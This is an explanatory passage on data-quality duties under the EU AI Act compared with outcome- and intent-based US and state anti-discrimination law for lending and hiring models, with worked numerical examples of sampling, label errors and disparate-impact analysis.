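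Even with a fixed number of records, there are two competing ideas of a good sample. Suppose a bank can afford 10,000 records, 90% of its applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B, and 5% of group A and 15% of group B default. The bank could match each group's share of applicants or take equal numbers from each group. The margins of error are again calculated for a rate near 50%.

| | Proportional sample | Equal-sized sample |
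|---|---|---|
| Records from group A | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Records from group B | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Margin of error, group A | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Margin of error, group B | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Overall default rate in the file | 6% | 10% |

The proportional sample gives the true overall default rate, 6%, but measures group B much less precisely. The equal-sized sample measures both groups equally well but overstates defaults among all applicants. On the Kullback–Leibler measure described earlier, the proportional sample scores a perfect 0 and the equal-sized sample scores about 0.51, worse than the score of the bank that expanded into a new city.

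Reweighting can correct the overall rate in the equal-sized sample. Counting each record from group A as 1.8 and each from group B as 0.2 restores the 90–10 split. This loses some precision, since for estimates across all applicants the weighted file is only about as informative as 6,100 records drawn at random.

Training on the proportional sample tends to minimise errors across all applicants, while testing on the equal-sized sample is more likely to reveal a problem in group B. Article 10 lets a provider meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so a bank could reasonably use the first for training and the second for testing.

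### Complete for what purpose?

Completeness is easy to measure if it means that every cell has an entry. A file with 10,000 rows and 12 columns is 99% complete if 1,200 of its 120,000 cells are blank. But if each blank is in a different row, 12% of the people have something missing. If 600 of them belong to group B, which has only 1,000 members in the file, a developer who deletes all incomplete rows will lose 60% of group B and about 7% of group A. The new file will have no blanks, but group B will be seriously under-represented.

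Some missing information never existed, such as repayment outcomes for the people a bank refused. The bank could get some of these outcomes by approving people at random, so a more complete file is strictly possible. But legislators probably did not intend "the best extent possible" to oblige a bank to lend to people it expects to default.

A list of relevant facts about a person can also always be extended. A lender might add rent payments, informal loans and help from relatives. Each addition makes the file more complete but reveals more about the applicant's private life. EU data protection law limits this by requiring organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Under Recital 67, the demand for complete and error-free data should not affect the use of techniques that protect privacy, so a provider may, for example, replace exact ages with ranges even though this loses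 information.

The words "in view of the intended purpose" make the duty more manageable. An auditor can't determine whether a file is complete in general, but can ask whether it contains what a lender needs to predict repayment of three-year car loans and, if not, what is missing.

### How many errors real data contains

Even widely used datasets contain errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to find suspicious labels in ten such datasets of pictures, text and sound, then had people review them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the part of ImageNet that developers use for testing.

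Credit files have errors too. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 consumers checked their reports from the three main credit bureaus with expert help. About a quarter found at least one possible error that could affect their credit score. A fifth disputed an error and got a report corrected, and about one in 20 had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. These figures count people with an error in at least one of three long reports, so the share of individual entries that were wrong would be much lower.

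The distribution of errors can matter more than their number. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 labels in the bank's file are wrong, an error rate of 2%. If the errors are spread evenly, 2% of each group's labels are wrong. If they all fall in group B, which has 1,000 records, 20% of that group's labels are wrong. A provider that reports only the overall rate would report 2% in both cases.

Checking a sample of records cannot prove that the rest are correct. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean records this upper limit is 1%, so a file of a million records could still contain 10,000 errors. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean records, and 100 errors could remain. Even a check of every record could miss errors, because the people checking can make mistakes.

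Calling a label an error assumes that the case has a correct answer. Whether a borrower missed a payment is a matter of fact, but competent people may disagree about whether a comment is offensive or a candidate is promising. Suppose 60% of careful readers consider a comment offensive. Two careful readers chosen at random will disagree about it 48% of the time. If a developer asks three and takes the majority view, the label will be "offensive" about 65% of the time and "not offensive" about 35% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake.

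Disagreement between raters can also reflect prejudice. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how toxic posts were and measured their racial attitudes. People who scored higher for racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts that way. A developer who chose only raters who agreed with one another could get consistent labels that share one group's prejudice. Keeping each rater's answers, along with some information about the raters, would at least let someone notice that prejudice.

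It is often unclear what counts as an error in the text used to train language models. Liza notes that such data has no human labels to check. A false statement in a novel isn't a mistake in the novel, and a racist post may be an accurate record of what somebody wrote. Removing every undesirable passage might not produce the best-behaved model, since Li and colleagues found that some toxic text in the training data made their small models easier to steer away from toxicity.

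### Checking for bias requires sensitive data

An auditor who compares ethnic groups has to know or estimate people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats the auditor's problem as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

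Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* illustrates the limits of this exception with two imaginary organisations. A bank that developed an AI system to decide on mortgages could probably have used the exception, but a dating app could not, because dating apps are not high-risk.

The 2026 amendments replaced Article 10(5) with a broader exception in a new Article 4a (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*). The new exception also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems and models. The dating app could now rely on this exception if it met the conditions. The legislators give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups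 from getting a service. For systems outside the high-risk rules, Article 4a permits checks for bias but does not require them.

The organisation may use sensitive data only as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. IAPP calls this a high legal hurdle, which obliges an organisation to keep checking whether it still needs the data. Article 4a also imposes six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
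- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It restricts access to authorised people and documents who had access.
- It does not let other parties have the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

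The Commission's original proposal for Article 4a, from November 2025, would have weakened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked to restore the stricter test and limit the broader exception to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. The final law restored "strictly". For systems outside the high-risk rules, it requires that the bias be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or risk unlawful discrimination, but it sets no minimum level of seriousness.

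Some of the safeguards make good audits harder. If a bank deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a model, it will have to collect the data again to find out whether the bias has returned. The ban on access by other parties could also make it difficult to hire an independent auditor. The auditor might be able to work on the bank's computers under the bank's control, but lawyers will have to settle whether the ban allows that.

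Small subgroups make the conflict worse. An organisation using random sampling would have to ask more than a million people about their health to find 1,070 with a condition that affects one in a thousand. Almost all of those asked would give up private information without belonging to the group the audit was meant to protect. People can also refuse to answer, and those who have suffered discrimination have more reason to do so.

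Synthetic data avoids some of this but has the same limits as name-swapping. An auditor can invent thousands of résumés that mention a wheelchair, but the invented people have no careers to check the model's predictions against.

### Disability and the limits of more data

The usual response to a poorly represented group is to collect more data about it. This is difficult for disability because the category covers people with very little in common. A deaf person, a wheelchair user and someone with epilepsy may belong to the same protected group, but a feature that helps a model assess one of them could be irrelevant to the others. Dividing the group into narrower categories makes each one more uniform but much smaller. It also makes privacy harder to protect, since replacing a name with a code won't hide the identity of the only deafblind applicant in a small town.

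In 2018, Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design in Toronto, described testing machine-learning models for self-driving vehicles with footage of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The models would have driven into her. The developers explained that the models had not yet been trained on enough examples of people in wheelchairs. After more training, the models produced the same result with greater confidence.

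Treviranus suspected that the models had learned how wheelchairs usually move, as one would expect from a method that minimises average error. Suppose 99 in 100 wheelchair users move in the direction they are facing. A model trained on ten examples may still assign a substantial probability to backward movement. A model trained on 10,000 will assign a probability of about 99% to forward movement, even for a user who moves backwards, unless something else in the picture distinguishes her from the others. The larger dataset represents wheelchair users better but makes the model more dangerous for her.

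This was one informal demonstration, and Treviranus could only guess at the cause. A few hundred recordings of people who push themselves backwards might still have taught the models to recognise the movement, just as pictures of women improved the smile detector described earlier. But the developers would have had to know that such people exist, and there will always be another way of moving that nobody thought to record. For those cases, changing the system can help more than adding data. A vehicle could slow down whenever it can't identify a movement, and an employer could let applicants ask for a human interview instead of an automated one.

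### What a duty about data can reasonably require

A law can require a provider to find out what is in its data and disclose what is missing, but it can't sensibly demand a guarantee that no one could give. For the bank, a useful record might state that the file has 10,000 three-year loans, all made before 2025, and excludes the 35% of applicants the bank refused. It might add that the file contains only 40 borrowers under 25, and that staff rechecked 300 randomly chosen labels and found six errors, so the true error rate is probably between 1% and 4%. A regulator could check each of these statements even if the data is imperfect.

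The most valuable part of Article 10 may be the duty to state what the data is supposed to measure. A search for errors would have found little wrong with the data behind the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. But if the provider had been required to state that it used cost as a measure of medical need, and to show separately for Black and white patients that this was justified, it would have had a good chance of finding the problem before hospitals used the program.

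The effort should depend on the purpose too. An error rate of 3% might be acceptable in a system that suggests training courses to employees, but not in one that decides who gets a kidney transplant. A provider should therefore explain why the remaining faults are tolerable for the intended use. It should give figures for each group large enough to measure and warn plainly about the groups that are too small.

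Companies may list the gaps in their data and then ignore them, but the record has some value even if the provider does nothing more. A lender that wants to offer loans to students could see from it that the bank's model was trained on data from only 40 people under 25, and test the model on its own customers before relying on it.

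## Laws that judge outcomes or intent

A regulator could check every statement in a bank's data record without learning whom the bank refuses. Discrimination law, by contrast, mostly concerns how a decision affected people or why someone made it. In the United States, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, and it usually requires intent. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that have unjustified unequal effects, even unintended ones. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but neither requires intent.

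### How disparate impact works

The US doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect and banned job discrimination, the company began requiring new recruits to its better departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined before these rules were still doing the work well.

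The Court accepted that the company might not have meant to discriminate, but held the requirements unlawful because nothing showed that they measured ability to do the jobs. Later cases and a 1991 statute turned this reasoning into three steps:

1. The person complaining identifies a practice and shows that it disadvantages a protected group.
2. The employer or lender can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need.
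3. The practice is still unlawful if another one would meet that need as well with a less unequal effect.

Until 2026, the official commentary on federal credit rules applied these steps to lending. Its example was a minimum income requirement for overdrafts, which could exclude more women than men. The lender could probably keep the requirement if income predicted repayment for that amount of credit. But if a check on existing debts would predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer women, the lender would have to use that check instead under the third step.

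The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to only some discrimination laws. It accepted disparate-impact claims about age in employment in 2005 and about housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), but it has rejected private disparate-impact claims under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Each decision depended heavily on the wording of the statute.

Disparate treatment is harder to prove. In a 1979 case about the constitutional ban on sex discrimination, the Court held that intent means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. An employer that keeps a test after learning it excludes more women than men may therefore lack the necessary intent.

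In the EU, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. In a Bulgarian case from 2015, an electricity company trying to prevent tampering had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but at normal height elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice told the national court to consider whether the company could protect its meters another way and, if not, whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim. EU courts can therefore reject a practice even if it has no workable alternative. The EU rules on race and sex cover access to services such as loans, but those on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation cover only employment and training.

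Neither doctrine makes the quality of training data a condition of liability. A lender can break the law by using a rule that excludes one group without good reason, even if its records are perfect, and it can comply despite terrible records if its decisions have no unjustified unequal effect. The data can still matter as evidence. If a lender defends a model by showing that it predicts default, applicants can reply that some of the recorded defaults are clerks' mistakes.

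The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) lets lenders use age in a credit-scoring system if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". This provision is an exception to the ban on using age, and it does not set a general standard for lenders' data.

### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Trump argued that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and all but requires businesses to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The first claim overstates the law, since showing an unequal effect is only the first of three steps in a disparate-impact case. The second is more serious, because an employer worried about being sued may well prefer to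 adjust its results rather than defend its methods in court.

In an executive order, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including those under Title VII, and to review pending cases and court settlements that relied on them. He also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws of this kind. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII. But if the government stops investigating such complaints, workers without lawyers lose important help.

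Agencies then began to remove the doctrine from their own regulations. The Justice Department published a rule on 9 December 2025 that rescinded its disparate-impact provisions under Title VI, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department took a similar step in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department did so in July.

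For lenders, the main change came when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", meaning disparate impact. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop credit discrimination by sex and marital status, and added race, age and other traits in 1976. In 1977 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulation that implements the act, said in it that Congress had intended such a test. The CFPB, which now writes the regulation, replaced that statement with its own in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July.

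The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected traits, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of those traits. The CFPB also deleted a warning that neutral factors in credit-scoring systems could be challenged under the effects test. The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special loan programmes for disadvantaged groups.

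### The dispute over the credit rule

The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the act. ECOA forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other traits. The statutes under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims also contain phrases about results. For example, Title VII forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. ECOA has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve had relied on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Bureau replied that Congress enacts a law's text, not the committee reports.

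The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself. It adds that regulators of both parties accepted the effects test for about 50 years, during which Congress amended the act several times without removing the test.

Critics who commented to the CFPB also pointed to a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and similar transactions. It forbids discrimination in much the same words as ECOA and doesn't mention results, yet the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it. The Bureau answers that the section also contains an exemption for property appraisers, who may consider any factor other than protected traits. An appraiser who marks a house down because of poor local schools isn't acting because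 of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless the section covered unintended effects. The Bureau found no comparable exemption in ECOA.

Critics also pointed to ECOA's rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They took this to mean that a violation can be unintentional. The Bureau thinks the words might instead distinguish degrees of intent, such as a deliberate plan and reckless disregard for the law. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA without analysing its text closely, although a higher court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two others assumed, without deciding, that such claims were possible.

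Either side could win on the wording alone. Unlike the housing and employment laws, this law has no phrase about results, but the home-loan section shows that such a phrase is not always necessary.

The Bureau also gave policy reasons. It feared that lenders would avoid new products that might increase access to credit, or would start weighing race to balance their results, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Critics objected that the Bureau gave no examples of lenders doing this. They added that credit differs from university admissions because approving one applicant's loan need not take a place from another.

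Many of the roughly 64,500 comments came from opponents, some of whom warned that intent would be especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The Bureau replied that disparate treatment still covers proxies and pretexts, and that the effects test could burden AI developers and so prevent some useful lending. The first part of this reply does not address proxies that arise in training. Training may give weight to a postcode because this reduces errors on past loans, without anyone at the bank choosing the postcode to exclude a racial group. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) also warned that the rule increases the risk from lenders' algorithms.

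Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their results. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left the courts to decide whether statistical gaps alone could prove disparate treatment.

### What remains, and the lawsuits

The rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act. Lawyers who advise lenders welcome the change on their blog, Consumer Finance Monitor, but warn that disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages, home-equity loans and other credit secured by a home. The rule is likely to have the largest effect on credit cards, personal loans, most car loans and some business lending. *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (HUD, 2026), a January 2026 proposal, would withdraw the housing department's own disparate-impact regulations.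 That would remove the government's guidance on how to decide such cases, but it could not overturn *Inclusive Communities*.

Many states have their own laws. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending, including automated decisions. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's challenge, which began on 3 September 2026. The association says that the rule lets people rely on national or census figures instead of a lender's own applicants, without showing that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also objects that the lender must prove that no less discriminatory method exists. These details could decide many cases. Even a lender that has tested ten alternative models can't easily prove that no other model would discriminate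 less.

The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that on 17 September fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment.

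Two lawsuits seek to overturn the federal credit rule. NFHA filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026 with Rise Economy, another advocacy group, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for discrimination. According to NCLC, the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the process had flaws, including a 32-day comment period and a poor analysis of costs and benefits. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. The two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually.

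The second suit began in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders can follow the new rule unless a court sets it aside. A court in a private case could still read the act differently, because since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

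### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on discrimination by AI systems, covering important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and the organisations using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful unequal impact as well as unequal treatment. Developers also had to document how they had examined their training data for possible bias. The law addressed outcomes through a duty of care, so an unequal result would not automatically have put a company in breach.

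The duty never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies instead on notice that a system is involved, an explanation of the decision and human review.

These protections help most with errors in one person's case. An applicant who learns that a bank confused her with someone else can have the mistake corrected. But if a bank's model rejects 58% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, each rejected applicant may get an accurate explanation, such as "short credit history", and none of them will see the gap. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, but someone would have to collect the evidence.

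### What other laws test

New York City requires some employers to publish the outcomes of their automated hiring tools but does not require those outcomes to be equal. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though that ratio might help someone sue under another law.

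Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, because many may not use such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that a tool has too little influence for the law to apply. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

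Illinois has a stronger rule for employment. Since 1 January 2026, an employer there may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions, and no proof of intent is needed. The employer also may not use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. This restricts the model's features, whatever its results. The law does not specify when a business reason excuses an unequal effect, so courts may have to rely on older discrimination law to decide.

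Texas chose the opposite approach in a law that took effect on the same day. It forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it states that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the provision if it follows the banking laws, so the Texas law adds few requirements for many lenders.

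The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the Canadian government proposed in June 2022, would have explicitly regulated output bias. It defined "biased output" as content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that "adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and without justification" on a ground such as race or sex, with an exception for outputs meant to reduce a group's disadvantages. Organisations responsible for high-impact systems would have had to identify and reduce the risk of biased output, even if their data was sound. An unequal output would not have counted as biased if it was justified, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so nobody tested how much justification it required.

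| Law | What it tests | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | How providers manage and examine their data | Applies to credit and hiring from 2 December 2027 |
| US Fair Housing Act | Intent, or unjustified unequal effects | In force |
| US credit regulation | Intent | In force since 21 July 2026, with two lawsuits pending |
| New Jersey rule | Unjustified unequal effects | Adopted December 2025, under challenge |
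| New York City, Local Law 144 | Whether employers audit and publish outcomes | In force, with weak compliance |
| Illinois, AI in employment | Discriminatory effects, and postcodes as proxies | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Texas, AI law | Intent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Reasonable care to prevent unequal treatment or impact | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Notice, explanation and human review | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
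| Canada, AI and Data Act | Unjustified unequal outputs | Lapsed in January 2025 |

### Neutral models for the US government

The federal government tests outputs when it buys language models, though for political slant rather than unequal effects. In an executive order of July 2025, Trump told agencies to buy only models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that should not shape a model's answers. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

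The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to put this into contracts. At a minimum, agencies should ask a supplier for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how it built and tested the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad outputs. They can request more, such as bias test results, but should avoid demanding secrets like the model's weights. An agency can cancel a contract if the supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem.

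The rules apply to government purchases and do not ban biased models from the private market. They also partly test intent, because a slant that a model picked up from its training text is not one the developer deliberately added. Such a model could still fail the general requirement of neutrality. The rules do not settle how to measure neutrality, and the political tests described earlier showed that a model can score well on one test and badly on another.

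### One lender under three tests

Suppose a lender makes unsecured personal loans using a model it trained on 10,000 past loans. Race is not one of the model's inputs, but income, debts and postcode are, and postcodes in the area reveal a good deal about race. Nobody at the lender has noticed that the training data has the label bias described earlier. Collections staff recorded late payers in group A as having repaid but equally late payers in group B as having defaulted.

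This year the model approves 1,200 of 2,000 applicants from group A (60%) and 420 of 1,000 from group B (42%), so the impact ratio is 0.7. An expert retrains the model after applying one definition of default to everyone. The new version approves the same number of loans, 1,620, with the same expected losses, but it approves 1,100 applicants from group A (55%) and 520 from group B (52%).

Under a duty like Article 10, the lender should have asked how staff produced the labels in its loan file, looked for bias that could lead to discrimination and taken suitable measures. Leaving race out of the model is no defence and may have made the bias harder to find. If the lender never looked for bias, it has probably breached the duty, and would have done so even if approvals had been equal. If it searched thoroughly but missed the staff's habit because the old collections notes no longer existed,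 it might still have done what was possible. The three-point gap that remains after it corrects the labels does not by itself put it in breach.

Under an outcome test, the applicants begin with the 18-point gap and identify the model as its cause. The lender replies that predicting default is a legitimate need. The applicants can challenge this by showing that the model partly predicts how staff recorded late payments. They can then offer the retrained model as an alternative. Because that model works as well and has a less unequal effect, the lender would probably lose if it refused to switch. If the labels had been sound and the gap had come entirely from differences in income and debts, the lender would have a much better defence.

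In the United States, whether the applicants can bring a disparate-impact claim now depends largely on where the lender operates and what secures its loans. The revised federal regulation gives them no such claim over unsecured credit, so they would have to rely on a state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. If the lender took borrowers' homes as security, the applicants could bring the claim under the Fair Housing Act.

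Under an intent test, the lender probably wins. It did not use race, did not know about the labels and included postcodes because they improved the predictions. The applicants would need evidence of intent, such as an email in which a manager proposed using postcodes to keep group B out. Even if the lender learned of the gap and kept the model because replacing it was expensive, it would not necessarily be discriminating because of race.

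An intent test could cause the lender more trouble if it tried to repair the gap in the wrong way. Accepting members of group B with lower scores than it requires of group A would be disparate treatment, because it treats people differently by race. Correcting the labels and applying the new model to everyone is much safer, because the lender can justify the change as fixing an error. The legal position is less clear if the lender has no such error to fix and chooses, from ten equally accurate models, the one with the smallest racial gap. That model would treat every applicant by the same rule, but the CFPB has objected to lenders changing their policies because of the racial results, and a court might have to decide whether that objection covers the choice of a model.

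## Whether regulators should judge data or outcomes

The lender in the last example could fail an outcome test even after checking its loan file carefully, or break a data duty even in a year when it approved both groups equally. Lawmakers have to decide which failure matters more, and many in the United States have chosen outcomes. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, covers 75 state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024, some of which became law. The bills most often addressed bias through rules on outputs, such as duties to test or audit a system for unequal effects. Others banned certain uses of AI, required procedures such as notice or human review, or restricted the facts a system could use.

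### The argument for judging outcomes

The case for outcomes runs as follows:

1. Biased outputs are what harm people.
2. Bias in the training data does not determine whether the outputs will be biased.
3. Developers can correct many faults in the data during training.
4. Nobody can guarantee flawless data.
5. Therefore regulators should test outputs instead of data.

A false record that nobody uses harms hardly anyone, so the first premise is sound for a single lender's data, but it is weaker when many organisations share data. Suppose a credit bureau leaves out rent payments and 500 lenders buy its reports. Outcome tests might reveal a gap at all 500, but none of the lenders could repair the reports, and Gillis thinks it unreasonable to expect a lender to collect everything that a credit bureau could. A single rule about the bureau's data would deal with the problem for all 500 lenders.

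There is good evidence that biased data does not determine a model's outputs. For example, prejudiced police searches can lead to a model that favours the people the police were prejudiced against. But a fault in the data can be a useful warning. A model trained to copy past admissions decisions will usually copy the prejudice in them, and anyone who knows where the labels came from can predict this before training starts. A regulator should not condemn a lender for its data alone, but it should not ignore such a warning until rejected applicants complain.

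The third premise, that developers can correct faults during training, supports a duty to record how people collected and labelled the data. The right correction depends on this information, as in the earlier example of one hiring file with three possible histories. If the law doesn't require anyone to record it, many developers will have to guess which correction to make.

Regulators can check training data without requiring it to be flawless, just as food inspectors check kitchens without requiring them to be sterile. If data should not be judged because nobody can guarantee that it is flawless, then outcomes should not be judged either, because test labels can be wrong, results for small groups are imprecise and reasonable measures of fairness conflict.

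Sound data does not guarantee fair outputs, and a model trained on flawed data can still produce fair ones. This justifies making outcomes the main standard, but it does not justify testing outputs instead of data.

### What happens when a lender removes inputs

Gillis makes the most detailed case for judging outcomes. She argues against what she calls the input fallacy, the belief that regulators can prevent discrimination by controlling which facts an algorithm uses, and tests this belief on an imaginary mortgage lender with real loan applications. The applications came from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston survey of mortgage lending in 1990 and included more than 40 facts about each applicant and loan, such as debts, credit history and self-employment status.

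The survey did not cover what happened to the loans, so Gillis simulated the defaults. She fitted a model to predict, without using race, which applications lenders had rejected, and scaled its results until the default rate among approved loans matched a published figure. This gave each applicant a probability of default, which she used in a random draw to determine who defaulted. The imaginary lender trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants and applied it to another 2,000.

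Gillis acknowledges that simulated defaults cannot support claims about real ones. If loan officers in 1990 were prejudiced, the simulation may reflect some of their prejudice, because it bases defaults on their rejections. But it can still show how removing inputs changes a model's predictions.

First, the lender left out race, but its model still rated a larger share of white applicants as low-risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2023) likewise observe that high-stakes predictions often differ between groups even when group membership is not an input. To show how much the other inputs can reveal, Gillis used them to predict age and marital status, two traits that US lending law protects. Given one applicant above the median age and one below it, her model could tell which was which 84% of the time. Given a married and an unmarried applicant, it could do so 90% of the time. These results show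 that the information was available to the lender's model, but not that the model used it.

Leaving race out of a model can even widen the gap in predicted risk between groups. In a separate, simpler simulation by Gillis, ability is equal across racial groups and reduces the risk of default, but colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A lender that knows only who went to college overstates the risk of minority borrowers, because many of those without degrees are able people whom colleges turned away. When the model also includes each borrower's race, it can weigh college attendance differently for each group, and the gap shrinks. Gillis does not claim that including race always helps, and she notes that it may be illegal.

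Next, the lender removed race and the ten features most closely correlated with it. The gap between the groups' median predictions narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing occurred only because the model had fewer features for telling people apart, so all its predictions moved closer together.

Removing proxies one at a time can fail because a combination of facts may reveal what no single fact does. Suppose half of each group owns an iPhone and half of each group applies before noon. Neither fact says anything about a person's group. But if group A's iPhone owners all apply in the morning and its other members in the afternoon, while group B does the opposite, the two facts together identify everybody's group. (Gillis also says that ordinary lending features reveal race better than postcodes do, but the accuracy figures printed with that claim point the other way.)

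Finally, the lender used only a short list of approved features, including income, debt-to-income ratio and loan terms. Its predictions bunched together and became less accurate. A short list can also exclude people whom other information would help. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had records that a widely available scoring model could not score. A lender limited to credit scores could not assess any of these people, but one that could consider rent payments might lend to some of them.

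### A test on hypothetical borrowers

Gillis proposes that regulators test a lender's prices. The lender chooses its features and trains its model as it likes. The regulator applies the model to a set of hypothetical borrowers whose groups it knows, and compares the interest rates each group would pay. The regulator can keep the set secret so that the lender can't adjust the model to suit it. Because the model sets prices automatically, the regulator can run the test before anyone borrows.

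She leaves regulators to decide how large a gap is unlawful, but suggests comparing borrowers who are alike in the respects that ought to matter, and comparing the new model with the method it replaces.

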